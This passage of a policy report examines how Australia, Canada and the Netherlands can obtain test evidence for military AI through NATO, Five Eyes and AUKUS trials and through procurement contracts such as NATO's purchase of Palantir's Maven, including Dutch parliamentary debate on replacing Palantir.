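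Purchasing then passes the obligation on to companies. Suppose the Netherlands has a target to provide a reconnaissance unit that can send AI-marked pictures to an allied headquarters using the confidence-score standard. The ministry would probably copy the standard into its tender, and a bidder that couldn't meet it would lose the contract. Tech Policy Press quotes a similar argument, that procurement, certification and operational standards in defence are already "de facto mandatory".

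This reply is convincing for radios, file formats and anything else that visibly fails when two forces connect their equipment. But a drone that misses trucks in snow can connect perfectly and send incomplete pictures for months before anyone notices. Neither NATO's AI strategies nor the Board's founding text shows that the certification standard has been written into a capability target or a tender. Even if it is, bidders will only have to follow its steps.

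The Dutch or Canadian ministry could close this gap in its own tenders. It could use NATO's process requirements for bidders' records and add its own limit, such as no more than 5% of vehicles missed in snow, measured on scenes the ministry supplies. The Principles of Responsible Use allow this because they are only a baseline. In a joint purchase, the ministry would have to persuade its partners to accept the extra limit, or pay for the snow trials itself and keep its drones grounded in winter until they pass.

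## Five Eyes, AUKUS and US-led working groups

For decades, officers, scientists and cyber specialists from the Five Eyes countries have agreed on common standards through groups that have no power over their governments. Australia can't ratify a NATO standard, so these groups are its main way to influence a rule before its allies settle on it. Canada can use them alongside NATO, while the Netherlands is outside most of them.

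### Councils, laboratories and a shared test programme

ABCANZ brings together the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand armies, and the Air Force Interoperability Council does the same for the five air forces. Both grew out of arrangements that wartime allies made in the late 1940s. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) connects the five countries' defence laboratories.

| Group | Who belongs | What it produces | What outsiders can see |
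|---|---|---|---|
| ABCANZ | Five armies | Standards, handbooks and exercises for fighting together | Some handbooks and summaries |
| Air Force Interoperability Council | Five air forces | Air standards and advice | Little beyond general descriptions |
| TTCP | Five countries' defence scientists | Shared research and joint trials | Selected reports |
| Multinational Test and Evaluation Program | The same five countries | Cooperation on test methods and facilities | The agreement's existence and general terms |
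| Cyber agencies | The same five, with others joining for particular documents | Security guidance | The full text of published guidance |

A standard from either council takes effect in a country's forces only if that country chooses to adopt it. A public AI test standard from either council is hard to find, though members may share a restricted one.

TTCP's work is better documented. In 2006 it published a guide to military experiments, under which an experiment is useful only if users can operate the new system and testers can detect a change in performance, trace that change to the system and relate the result to real operations. In 2018 its scientists, including Canadians, used a common control system to direct several countries' autonomous vehicles at Jervis Bay in Australia.

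The test programme could most help a country that wants its own evidence. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, describes US agreements that let partners use each other's test facilities and pay per use, so nobody has to fund a joint range. Australia could then fly a drone in Canadian snow and pay only for the days it needed. Stanley-Lockman adds that if a system performs predictably in an unfamiliar setting, allies can see that it is fit for more than American test procedures. The Netherlands had a bilateral test agreement with the United States in 2021 but wasn't in the five-country programme. It could therefore seek time on an American range, but it was not part of the five countries' discussions of common methods.

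The cyber agencies publish the most. In April 2024, agencies from all five countries issued joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. It advises organisations to run a full evaluation before installing a new version of a model, to check that accuracy, performance and security are within acceptable limits. This is a stricter trigger for retesting than many military rules contain, but the user still has to decide what is acceptable. Membership is also more flexible, and Dutch and German agencies joined the five in December 2025 for guidance on AI in industrial control systems. Members can also publish alone, as the Australian Signals Directorate did in July 2026 with guidance on using AI agents in cyber defence (Digital Policy Alert, *Signals Directorate published guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems*, 2026).

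### The first AUKUS trials

AUKUS has tested military AI more openly than the older groups, under Pillar II, the technology part of the pact. The first trial took place on Salisbury Plain in England in April 2023. Teams from the three countries built joint models to detect and track military vehicles, and ran them on a British Ghost drone and an Australian CT220, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). Engineers retrained models during flight and added new targets. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) confirmed that the partners also exchanged models and used them on each other's drones.

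More than 70 people took part and the teams applied "test and evaluation processes", but neither government published how many vehicles the models found or missed. The ground vehicles named by the UK Ministry of Defence were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior, a Viking robot, an old Abbot self-propelled gun and one former Eastern Bloc troop carrier. A model that scored well on British tanks at a British training area might still not recognise Russian ones elsewhere. If the organisers had only one vehicle of each type, the model could also have learned that vehicle's marks and dents.

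In an AUKUS trial in South Australia in late 2023, Australian scientists attacked British and American ground robots with electronic warfare, lasers and navigation interference. The unarmed robots had to complete missions and stay connected to their network. This is a good design for a buyer because the attackers' country hadn't supplied the robots, so it had no product to defend. To use the results, the buyer would need to know how many missions the robots completed with and without the attacks. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) describes the attacks but doesn't give these figures.

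The third trial was part of Project Convergence, a US Army experiment that Janes dates to February and March 2024. A British RedKite drone detected opposing forces, and a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm the find. A uniformed "AI officer" then checked the information before an Australian XT-8 drone carried out a simulated strike. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* quotes Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, as saying that the three countries could now use any combination of their datasets, models, algorithms and platforms.

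That flexibility multiplies the testing required. Three models and three types of drone make nine pairings, and a model that works with one camera may do worse with another. Showing an error rate below 1% for each pairing would take at least 2,691 trials, or 299 per pairing, unless engineers could show that some pairings behave alike.

### Retraining in ten hours

Sablon also said that the partners could collect data, train and test a model, and adapt to an unexpected threat in less than ten hours. The most informative figure that officials have published about the trials is therefore a measure of speed. If the testers wanted 299 new trials after each retraining, they would have about two minutes per trial, even if they used all ten hours for testing.

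Testing the model on stored pictures would be much faster and would show whether retraining had made it worse at recognising familiar vehicles, but there are no stored pictures of a vehicle that first appeared that morning. If a team took 40 pictures of it and trained on 30, only ten would remain for testing. Even if the model identified the vehicle correctly in all ten, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 26%, and only if the pictures were independent. A commander might reasonably use such a model to decide where to look next. A national rule should specify what else the commander may use it for, and how much more testing it needs before it can support a strike.

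Sharing data brings a similar trade-off. Sablon told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems solely on US operational data. Australian images should help a model cope with Australian terrain. But Australia would be better off keeping some images back, even from close allies, so that it can test models on data its partners' engineers haven't seen.

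### Patrol aircraft, swarms and underwater drones

Britain has supplied AI to the United States as well as receiving it. In December 2023, the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. In July 2025, jointly developed models ran on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft and analysed data from all three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that listen for submarines.

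Before that flight, the project team had tested new versions of the algorithms against each other at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Such a test shows which version is better, but not whether it is good enough. If one version found 60% of submarines and another 70% (invented figures), the second would win, but a force that required 80% should reject both. Officials also say that the models can locate and identify submarines faster than people could alone. That speed doesn't help if the models mistake a whale for a submarine, and officials haven't published the false alarm rate.

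The March 2026 trial returned to Salisbury Plain with swarms of up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises. Soldiers gave the drones areas to search, and the drones divided the ground among themselves and sent back pictures. Repeated rounds of identification and confirmation made the models better at finding targets in woodland and almost constant rain. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's defence science agency, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the partners retrained models in the field and exchanged them "through common standards". The three-week trial ended with assessed missions to test the operators and the limits of the technology.

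The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes how the countries in the trial also pooled training images and worked on common rules for what a swarm may do. Agreeing on those rules may matter more to Australia than the data link, because a shared rule on when a drone must wait for a person is in practice a safety standard. Neither the rules nor the mission scores are public.

Trials at sea have been larger. More than 200 people tested about 30 new systems off Australia's east coast in late 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence. At a further exercise off San Diego in October 2026, the British company DAS presented software that lets underwater drones divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a command post. The company's lead consultant, quoted in *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (Newsroom America, 2026), said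 this improves reliability when communications fail. Less direction also gives a supervisor fewer chances to intervene, so a buyer would want to know how often the drones made bad decisions while out of contact.

The public accounts show that soldiers and aircrew could operate the systems, which meets TTCP's first condition. Rain, woodland and jamming made the conditions somewhat realistic. But people outside the partnership cannot judge whether performance changed, or whether AI caused the change, without scores and a comparison with crews who did not use AI.

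The AUKUS governments probably hold much of this test evidence. British defence minister Luke Pollard told parliament in June 2026 that the three countries' AI project agreement includes evaluating the "resilience and dependability" of autonomous systems (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS*, 2026). Australian scientists helped design and run the trials, so they have probably seen results that a foreign customer would have to request. AUKUS may therefore be Australia's best source of test evidence on allied AI, although the Australian public cannot verify this.

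It is less clear how a poor result would stop a system. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* promised that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", but did not define "proven". A definition is becoming urgent. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) announced the partners' first joint "signature project", under which they plan to start delivering equipment for underwater drones in 2027. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros argues that the partners should judge success by performance against agreed operational requirements and by how long it takes to field a system, rather than by the number of demonstrations. With such requirements, Australia would help set the threshold instead of accepting one already built into a finished product. It might then need its partners' consent to change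 the common requirement, so it would still want the right to apply a stricter one at home.

### Whether Britain's rules have spread

JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, offers Australia and Canada a detailed model from outside the United States. Published in November 2024, it applies across the Ministry of Defence and turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for project teams. It requires performance targets, separate verification data and a record of known weaknesses. A public revision of the directive is hard to find.

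The five British principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Australia's 2026 policy has five that are almost the same: effects on people, accountability, explainability, unintended bias and harm, and reliability and security. Its pairing of bias with harm is closer to the British list than to NATO's "bias mitigation" or the Pentagon's "equitable". This suggests some British influence but doesn't prove it, because the civilian ethics framework behind the Australian policy already included human-centred values, reliability, explainability and accountability. The published policy doesn't contain the British testing rules, which would have been more useful.

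Canada published its AI strategy in 2024 and Britain published JSP 936 later that year, so the Canadian strategy can't have copied the finished directive. Any British influence would have to appear in the risk framework and operating practices that Canada planned to write afterwards. Before British forces use foreign AI, a responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if a partner has approved it. This rule would suit Canada particularly well, because Canada already asks commanders to ensure that allied AI complies with Canadian law and policy, and the rule would specify who must sign off.

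### The AI Partnership for Defense and a British–Canadian proposal

All three middle powers belong to the AI Partnership for Defense. The Pentagon founded this forum in September 2020 with 12 countries, including Australia and Canada. The Netherlands joined in 2021 with Germany and Singapore. Defence officials use the forum to compare their work on ethics, data, training and the adoption of AI. It has no power to approve systems or bind its members.

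The forum let the Netherlands hear American plans early and describe its own without being in the Five Eyes, but it depended on the United States as host. There is little public evidence of recent meetings, so the partnership may have lapsed or may be meeting unannounced. Either way, a middle power can't safely build its testing plans around it.

Britain and Canada could set up something more durable themselves. In 2024, RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance* proposed that the two countries lead a coalition of middle economies on AI standards. Its proposals covered data protection, cybersecurity, start-ups, education and health, but not joint defence testing or procurement. In their 2026 RUSI commentary, McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern went much further, proposing pooled testing and joint purchases. Both are proposals by outside writers, not government commitments.

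Pooling could save Canada a lot of money. In the earlier invented example, 299 trials cost C$598,000. If Britain bought 2,000 drones and Canada bought 20, and they split the bill by number of drones, Canada would pay about C$5,900. But Britain would pay 99% of the cost and might see little reason to test in deep snow. Canada would have to get its winter conditions into the agreement at the start, or offer something in return, such as its test ranges or a library of snow scenes.

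### Small groups and the countries outside them

The best argument for small groups is that governments will tell a few trusted partners about failures they would not disclose to 32 NATO allies. Small groups can also move quickly. AUKUS went from a first trial to exchanging models between six-drone swarms in three years, without having to wait for ratification.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check or copy the work. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence released a heavily redacted paper on AUKUS technology cooperation. One of its few unredacted passages names four companies in the 2023 trial and refers readers to the British press release. New Zealand officials may know much more, but their parliament and public have little beyond the partners' publicity.

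American influence is harder to measure. The UK government named seven US government bodies and one Australian body among the participants in the 2024 trial. Its 2023 list had three American bodies and two Australian ones. These counts reveal little about who made the decisions, and Australia has since led a major exercise. Software may be a stronger source of influence. In 2024 the partners' drones worked through a plug-in for an American map application, and the US Air Force's research laboratory planned to distribute the plug-in more widely. If it becomes the usual way to connect a drone, its designers will have decided which warnings and confidence scores an Australian operator sees.

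Australia's access also depends on its partners' willingness to keep sharing, and a group without a treaty can admit or exclude others freely. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that Japan joined an AUKUS trial of underwater communications in July 2025. The partners did not name Canada, a Five Eyes member, among the participants in the AI trials of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

AUKUS work may reach the Netherlands through NATO, although it is not a member of AUKUS. NATO working groups must look for a suitable existing standard before they write one, and the United States and Britain belong to both groups. After years of joint trials, they could propose an AUKUS format for exchanging AI models to NATO. Dutch experts could comment on it, but they would not have seen the test results behind it, and changing a format that three countries already use would be expensive. The Dutch defence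 ministry would do well to ask for the test results before it ratifies the standard.

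## Procurement: the rules and test evidence that come with a purchased system

NATO's principles, Australia's policy settings and any format the AUKUS partners agree on bind a supplier only when a customer writes them into a purchase contract. Along with the software, the buyer takes on the supplier's training data, its judgment of what error rate is tolerable, its update schedule and its conditions of use. A small country can change more of these before it signs the contract than afterwards.

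### Eight steps of a purchase

The table follows the vehicle-marking drone from the first requirement to the day its software goes out of use.

| Step | What a small buyer can demand | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Its own conditions, error limits and level of human control | Design choices the supplier made for its largest customer |
| Tender | Results by condition from every bidder | Trials that a bidder ran and left out |
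| Supplier's evidence | Counts of trials and errors, model version, known failures | Training data, and results that belong to another government |
| Acceptance trial | A blind test on the buyer's own scenes before final payment | Why the software fails where it does |
| Licence | The right to test, keep results and share them with allies | Source code and the trained model itself |
| Integration | Documented interfaces and complete logs | Faults inside other companies' components |
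| Updates | Advance notice and the right to stay on the old version | What changed in the model and its training |
| Withdrawal | A notice period, a working copy and the return of its data | Pressure on the supplier from its home government |

A country that wants a purchased system to follow its national rules has to write them into the requirements. Polly Scully, Palantir's defence lead in Britain, told Janes in May 2026 that the company's system keeps a human in the loop but can automate targeting as far as a military customer wants, within the law. Another representative gave the example of a message sent over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Canada's AI strategy requires a human in the loop for lethal force, and this pilot arguably satisfies it, even if nothing in the cockpit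 helps the pilot tell a tank from a tractor. Canada would have to specify what the person must be able to see and how long they have to decide, because Palantir could build to such a rule but has no reason to write one for Canada.

In the tender, the ministry can exclude companies that withhold test results broken down by weather and terrain. Excluding them works only if at least one acceptable bidder remains. If the only candidate withholds the results, the ministry has to give up either the condition or the purchase, and the candidate knows this. Even a buyer with many bidders would struggle to find out what each one left out, because a company that ran ten trials can submit an accurate report of only the best three.

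*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) argues that a government may know the brand names in its contract without knowing what the developers designed the systems to prioritise or refuse. A buyer can discover some of this itself. Before buying a language model to help staff officers, for example, it can give the model 500 typical requests and count the refusals. This test won't show why the model refused or whether the next version will refuse more.

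The acceptance trial is the buyer's best chance to produce its own evidence, because the supplier is still waiting to be paid. The two sides have to agree how many errors to allow. Suppose the ministry wants 95% confidence that the drone misses fewer than 5% of vehicles in snow. It could demand 59 trials without a miss, but a good drone that misses only 2% would have a 30% chance of passing (0.98^59), so a sensible company would refuse the clause or raise its price. If the contract allows up to four misses in 181 trials, a drone at the 5% limit still has less than a 5% chance of passing, while the good drone's chance rises to about 70%. At a hypothetical price of C$2,000 per trial, the fairer test costs C$362,000 instead of C$118,000. The two sides have to settle in the contract who pays the difference and whether a company that fails may try again with a corrected model.

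The licence determines what the buyer may do with the product. Gupta writes that France withheld the source code of the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare suite when it sold Rafale fighters to India. India therefore needs French authorisation for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. Source code is less useful for judging an AI model, whose behaviour comes mostly from the numbers it learned in training. A programmer could read every line of the drone's code and still not know how often it misses a truck in snow. A small buyer that can win only one concession should probably ask for the right to test every version and share the results with named allies. Some commercial software licences forbid customers to publish test results, and a clause like that would prevent allies from pooling evidence. Access to the code and the trained model becomes valuable if the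 supplier stops cooperating, so buyers sometimes have a third party hold a copy.

Governments can also exercise control through ownership. In August 2026, State Secretary Boswijk answered parliamentary questions about the Dutch defence ministry's cooperation agreement with the drone-software company Intelic, which includes an option on a "golden share" in the company (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Boswijk (Defensie)*, 2026). A golden share usually gives its holder a veto over major decisions, such as a sale of the company. It could let the ministry block an unwelcome buyer, but officials would still need test results to know the software's error rate.

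Integration creates errors that neither side's earlier tests could have found. A supplier tests its own product, but only the buyer has the mix of radios, maps and old databases that the product must work with. If the drone reports positions in one coordinate system and the headquarters map expects another, a reported position can appear on the wrong street even though both systems meet their specifications. Someone has to be responsible for checking that the combined system works, and a ministry short of engineers will be tempted to give that job to the main supplier, which would then be checking its own work.

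Gupta proposes requiring suppliers to disclose material changes to a model's capability or accuracy when they update it. The ministry can define "material" itself, for example as more than ten changed answers when it runs the old and new versions on 1,000 stored scenes. Counting changed answers is safer than comparing error rates, because an update that corrects 30 errors and introduces 30 new ones leaves the error rate unchanged but alters the model's answers in 60 scenes.

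Gupta would also prohibit suppliers from unilaterally withdrawing service during a conflict. This clause would not bind the supplier's government, which could still order the company to stop, as Washington's export controls showed in June 2026. The customer might win compensation later, but that would do little to help a unit in the field. Gupta also fears less obvious pressure, such as slower responses, lower accuracy or an older model in place of the best one. The buyer could detect much of this by regularly testing the system on stored scenes, provided it owns the scenes and can test the version its forces use.

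### Maven Smart System NATO

NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System shows how quickly a large buyer can go through these steps. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys much of the alliance's information technology, completed the deal on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. The software went to Allied Command Operations, which commands NATO's military operations, for intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO didn't disclose the price and that US commands around the world already used Maven heavily.

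Allies agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without a competition, a representative of SHAPE, NATO's operational headquarters, told Rozouvan for *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. The representative described Maven as already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. Real use is good evidence that the software runs on military networks and that officers find it helpful. It is much weaker evidence of how often the software's proposals are wrong, because a busy headquarters seldom goes back to count the errors. A Dutch tester would want to know which nine countries use Maven, what tasks they use it for, how many proposals the officers checked and how many they rejected.

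An official from NATO's transformation command told Rozouvan in April 2025 that the alliance would demonstrate Maven at that year's interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it alongside other systems. NATO expected to be using it by May. The official looked forward to deeper involvement in the 2026 exercises. NCIA's announcement contains no test results, and published error rates for the NATO version are hard to find. NATO may hold restricted results, and the Pentagon's long experience with Maven may have given the alliance good reasons to move quickly. But allied parliaments can't tell from the public record what the system had to achieve before it went into service.

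In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes that NATO had installed Maven at SHAPE and at its command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and that Norfolk would follow in April or May. He also said that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", which suggests that NATO is discovering some of the system's uses after buying it. Each new use needs its own evidence, because a tool that drafts good supply plans may rank targets badly.

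In November, the Forces News article *Melting the frozen middle* reported that Maven had reached initial operating capability earlier in 2026. That is a more modest term than the full technical operational capability that NATO announced in June. The two terms may refer to different stages, but neither specifies an error rate. The article adds that everybody in Allied Command Operations can now use Maven, that all 32 allies have access and that NATO expects to extend it to the whole organisation. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the rollout, thinks the main obstacle is middle-ranking officers who prefer their PowerPoint slides. Some of them are probably just attached to old habits, but others may have seen a wrong answer. A table of results by task would help to tell the two groups apart.

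Several allies have also bought the company's software. Poland signed for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). Denmark has a seven-year deal that includes Maven, although it is now looking for a local replacement. Britain has a three-year contract worth £240 million that covers work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. Desmarais, in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*, lists these deals alongside governments that refused. Each purchase makes Maven more useful to the next ally, because more partners can exchange data through it, and makes choosing another system more expensive.

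Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads NATO's transformation command, told Politico in 2026 that Europe had no real alternative to Maven. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir’s military* reports that remark alongside a Franco-German declaration to examine a sovereign European "digital backbone" for defence, starting from Arcadia, a French command system with AI. The French army planned to try its own system in a NATO exercise in June 2026, according to Ruitenberg's *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026). Vandier may still be right, because a system that one army can take to an exercise needs much more work before 32 countries can use it every day, with training, support and connections to their older equipment. If he is right, an ally that rejects Maven today will have to manage with slower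 tools for some years, which is a large sacrifice to make over most test failures.

Palantir executive Louis Mosley told Reuters in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026). Ukraine had just accused Washington of slowing Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports the same assurance and notes that the German armed forces are doing without the software. The claim comes from the seller, but it is plausible for software that runs on a customer's own servers. The lack of an off switch would protect the customer from suddenly losing the installed version, but the customer would still depend on new models, security fixes and specialist support to keep that version useful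 over time.

### The Dutch plan to replace Palantir

The Netherlands hosts a Maven installation, and its own forces use Palantir software. In June 2026, after a news report that Palantir could access secret defence data, Derk Boswijk, the state secretary (junior minister) for defence, answered Jagtenberg, the D66 member who had also asked about national standards for military AI. He told parliament that the Dutch had used Palantir since 2010, on a very limited and compartmentalised scale. Desmarais reports that Boswijk wanted a "fully fledged alternative" within two years.

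Boswijk explained his two-track policy in a letter to parliament on 29 June (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2026). The primary track is a European AI decision-support system whose guiding principles include legal sovereignty, open standards and control over data. In the first phase, the ministry is working out the technical building blocks and judging how mature the European alternatives are. Officials are discussing a joint development programme with Germany, France, Britain and Norway. Later, the ministry will set up a special integration unit to install the system, test it and bring it into service. Boswijk expected the base to be operational by mid-2028, after which his forces could gradually stop using Palantir.

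The second track keeps Palantir in use until then, because Boswijk considers its operational benefit substantial. He listed three safeguards for the interim:

- Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and the required security screening may have access to the network.
- All data stays under Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud, and none moves to a data centre outside the Netherlands.
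- Palantir staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, such as catalogue information, records of where data came from and usage statistics.

These are sensible rules about data and control. Gupta explains that the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world. A company that holds only metadata has much less to hand over. Other arrangements are stricter. The Dutch police run their Palantir software with their own team in their own data centres, according to *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir* (Van der Burg, 2026). Desmarais reports that Thomas Daum, Germany's head of cyber defence, called letting company staff into the national database inconceivable at present, and that the German armed forces turned to European suppliers.

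None of the three safeguards measures accuracy. If the software proposes 50 targets in a day and five are wrong (invented figures), those five will still be wrong even if every employee on the network is a screened Dutch citizen and every file is in the Dutch cloud. The third safeguard makes errors harder for the supplier to find, since its staff can't see the operational data in which they occur. The ministry therefore has to detect, record and report those errors itself. Boswijk's letter describes a test phase for the future European system but gives no test results or error limits for the Palantir software his forces already use.

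The letter is also vague about money. Boswijk wrote that the ministry was still working out the necessary investment and fitting it into the defence budget. Six days earlier, the ministry's chief information officer had advised him in an internal note to send the letter. That note, Ministerie van Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’*, places the investment in the 2026 defence white paper. Both statements can be true if the white paper set aside a sum before anyone knew the cost. The note lists "none" under legal considerations. Because it concerned a letter to parliament rather than a weapon, this doesn't show that lawyers failed to review the software. But software that can influence attacks raises the question of legal review, which neither document mentions.

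### What happened after the letter

Members of parliament wanted a firmer commitment. *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) had already called in May for a move from Palantir to European alternatives. Dassen, who belongs to the pro-European party Volt, argued that European forces work together better with shared systems. A second *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026), tabled on 2 July, asked the government to end all use of Palantir within two years and pointed out that the defence ministry also uses Palantir through NATO's Maven. The published text doesn't include a voting result. Dutch motions put political pressure on ministers but don't legally bind them.

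The reference to NATO makes this demand much harder to meet than Boswijk's plan. The ministry can replace its own software without asking an ally, but it can't remove Maven from Brunssum, and Dutch officers in NATO headquarters will presumably keep using whatever the alliance provides. In written answers of 1 September, Van der Burg, the state secretary for the interior, named interoperability within NATO as one reason for keeping Palantir for now. He also called concrete government-wide timetables for reducing risky dependencies unrealistic, partly because technology changes so fast. Boswijk's date of mid-2028 departs from that view and, for the same reason, may not hold.

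On 8 October, Jagtenberg, Struijs and a third member proposed in *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn* (2026) that the government and European industry agree on a concrete timeline for an alternative within two years. They evidently didn't regard the June letter as such a timeline. Boswijk told parliament on 27 October that he expected to have a European alternative before the end of 2028, Monterie reported in *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir* (2026). This may be a delay of several months, or a later milestone than the "base" in the letter. The new system won't replace Palantir one for one. The ministry wants a European product for each building block. Boswijk had suppliers in mind for some of them, but he expected that combining all the blocks into a working system would take the most time.

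The ministry's record gives reason for caution. Its general IT renewal programme, GrIT, is at least three years late and has cost €3 billion, and Monterie reports that only two of its 42 blocks are finished. The delayed parts include a private cloud platform, and it is unclear from the June letter whether the private cloud that holds the Palantir data depends on it. Boswijk expects to complete GrIT by the end of 2030, two years after Palantir is due to be replaced.

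He also told parliament that he couldn't say whether the new platform would perform better than Palantir's, because technology might look completely different in two years. The products might indeed change that much, but the ministry could still compare them. It could collect a few hundred staff tasks now, have experienced officers agree on the right answers, and record how the current system does. In 2028 it could give the new system the same tasks, plus some that reflect newer threats. Without those records, the Dutch will have to choose between the two systems based on demonstrations and price.

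The Dutch parliament is still trying to find out how much the country's forces depend on American software. On 26 October, Boswijk replied to one set of questions about Palantir (*Antwoord van de leden Kathmann en Bolhuis over de afhankelijkheid*, 2026). A day later, Dassen asked whether the ministry had long been running a pilot to study a purchase of Maven, and if so why parliament hadn't heard about it (*Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft ‘gevaarlijke’ grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'*, 2026). On 17 November, the government postponed its answer (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over het FTM-artikel*, 2026). Such delays are common, and the question doesn't prove that a pilot exists. If one does, its results would be the kind of national test evidence that is not publicly available in the Netherlands. Jagtenberg and Boujdaini asked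 for a list of every place where Dutch forces use products from Anduril, another American defence company (*Het artikel ‘Na Palantir gaat Defensie opnieuw in zee met een controversieel*, 2026).

### Canadian and Australian purchases

Anduril also supplies Australia, on different terms. In 2022 its Australian branch and the Australian government agreed to share the cost of three prototypes of Ghost Shark, a large, long-range underwater drone. In September 2025 the government ordered a fleet for A$1.7 billion over five years, including maintenance and further development. An early partner can influence the requirement and see how the prototypes fail, which a buyer of a finished product can't. It also becomes reluctant to cancel after paying for the development. Australia's scientists probably know how often the prototypes lost their way or needed rescue, but the government has promoted the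 programme mainly for its speed and local jobs. Dutch officials considering Anduril products would benefit from asking Australia for the trial results, if the contract allows it to share them.

In December 2023, Canada announced that it would buy 11 MQ-9B drones from the American company General Atomics for C$2.49 billion. The government expected the first delivery only in 2028, partly because the aircraft needs changes for Canadian use, including flights in the Arctic. The purchase shows that a small buyer can require a system to suit its own climate if it accepts the added expense and delay. Pilots on the ground control these drones, so the example concerns an aircraft's fitness for cold weather more than the errors of an AI model. Snow trials for image software would be considerably cheaper than these changes to an aircraft.

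Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy, published in February 2026, aims to reduce such dependence. Its order of preference is to build in Canada, then to develop with trusted partners, and last to buy abroad on conditions that benefit Canada. The government wants Canadian companies to win 70% of defence acquisitions within ten years. A domestic supplier of drone software would be easier to inspect, could test in Canadian winters from the start, and would be less exposed to an American export order, though its chips and underlying models might still come from the United States.

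Preferring domestic suppliers won't by itself produce better software. A Canadian company can train its model on summer pictures too, and a ministry with political reasons to support it may be slower to fail its product. If only one Canadian company makes a system, it has much the same bargaining power as a sole foreign supplier. The strategy would do more for safety if contracts gave the government rights to test data and required the same published pass-fail procedure from Canadian and foreign bidders.

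### Replacing the model and keeping the rules

The Dutch plan to buy separate building blocks resembles a proposal by Wei and Shu in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026). They argue that a state loses authority when a company's model contains the rules of use as well as performing the analysis. The company can then change what the military may do by changing which requests the model refuses, updating the model or ending the service. They also describe a slower process in which officers and buyers adjust their expectations to whatever the dominant product does well. They recommend that the state put the rules in a software layer it owns and treat each commercial model as a replaceable part behind that layer.

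In the drone example, pictures would arrive with a label recording their source and quality. A commercial model would mark vehicles and return the marks in a common format. State-owned software would then apply national rules, such as requiring a second analyst to confirm any mark over a town. An authorised officer would decide what to do with the result, and a log would record the model version, the rules applied and each human decision. If the supplier withdrew or an update went wrong, the ministry would connect another model or return to an older version. Allies could standardise the format, the log and the approval steps while each used a different model and its own national rules.

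A common format would fit the alliance better than a common product. The Netherlands could keep its rule about towns when it changes supplier, and a Canadian headquarters could see from the log whether an analyst had confirmed a mark. The format also saves integration work. Connecting each of four models to each of six military applications takes 24 links, but only ten are needed if they all connect to one interface.

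Those ten links take more work than the comparison suggests. The ministry would become a software developer, with a permanent team to write the interface, maintain it and persuade suppliers to support it. GrIT suggests how hard that can be. A common format may also drop features that only the best model has. If one model can outline a half-hidden vehicle but the format records only a point on a map, the outline is lost. Suppliers who profit from a closed product have little reason to help, at least until enough buyers ask for the same interface.

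Test evidence is the larger difficulty, because a new model can fit the interface perfectly and still make different errors. The same confidence score may also correspond to a different accuracy, as it can between two allies' drones. Suppose the national rule lets marks with a score of 0.8 or more go straight to the shared map. If 80% of these marks were correct with the old model and only 60% are with the new one, the same rule lets through 400 errors per 1,000 marks instead of 200. The log would still show full compliance. The ministry has to set the cut-off again for every model.

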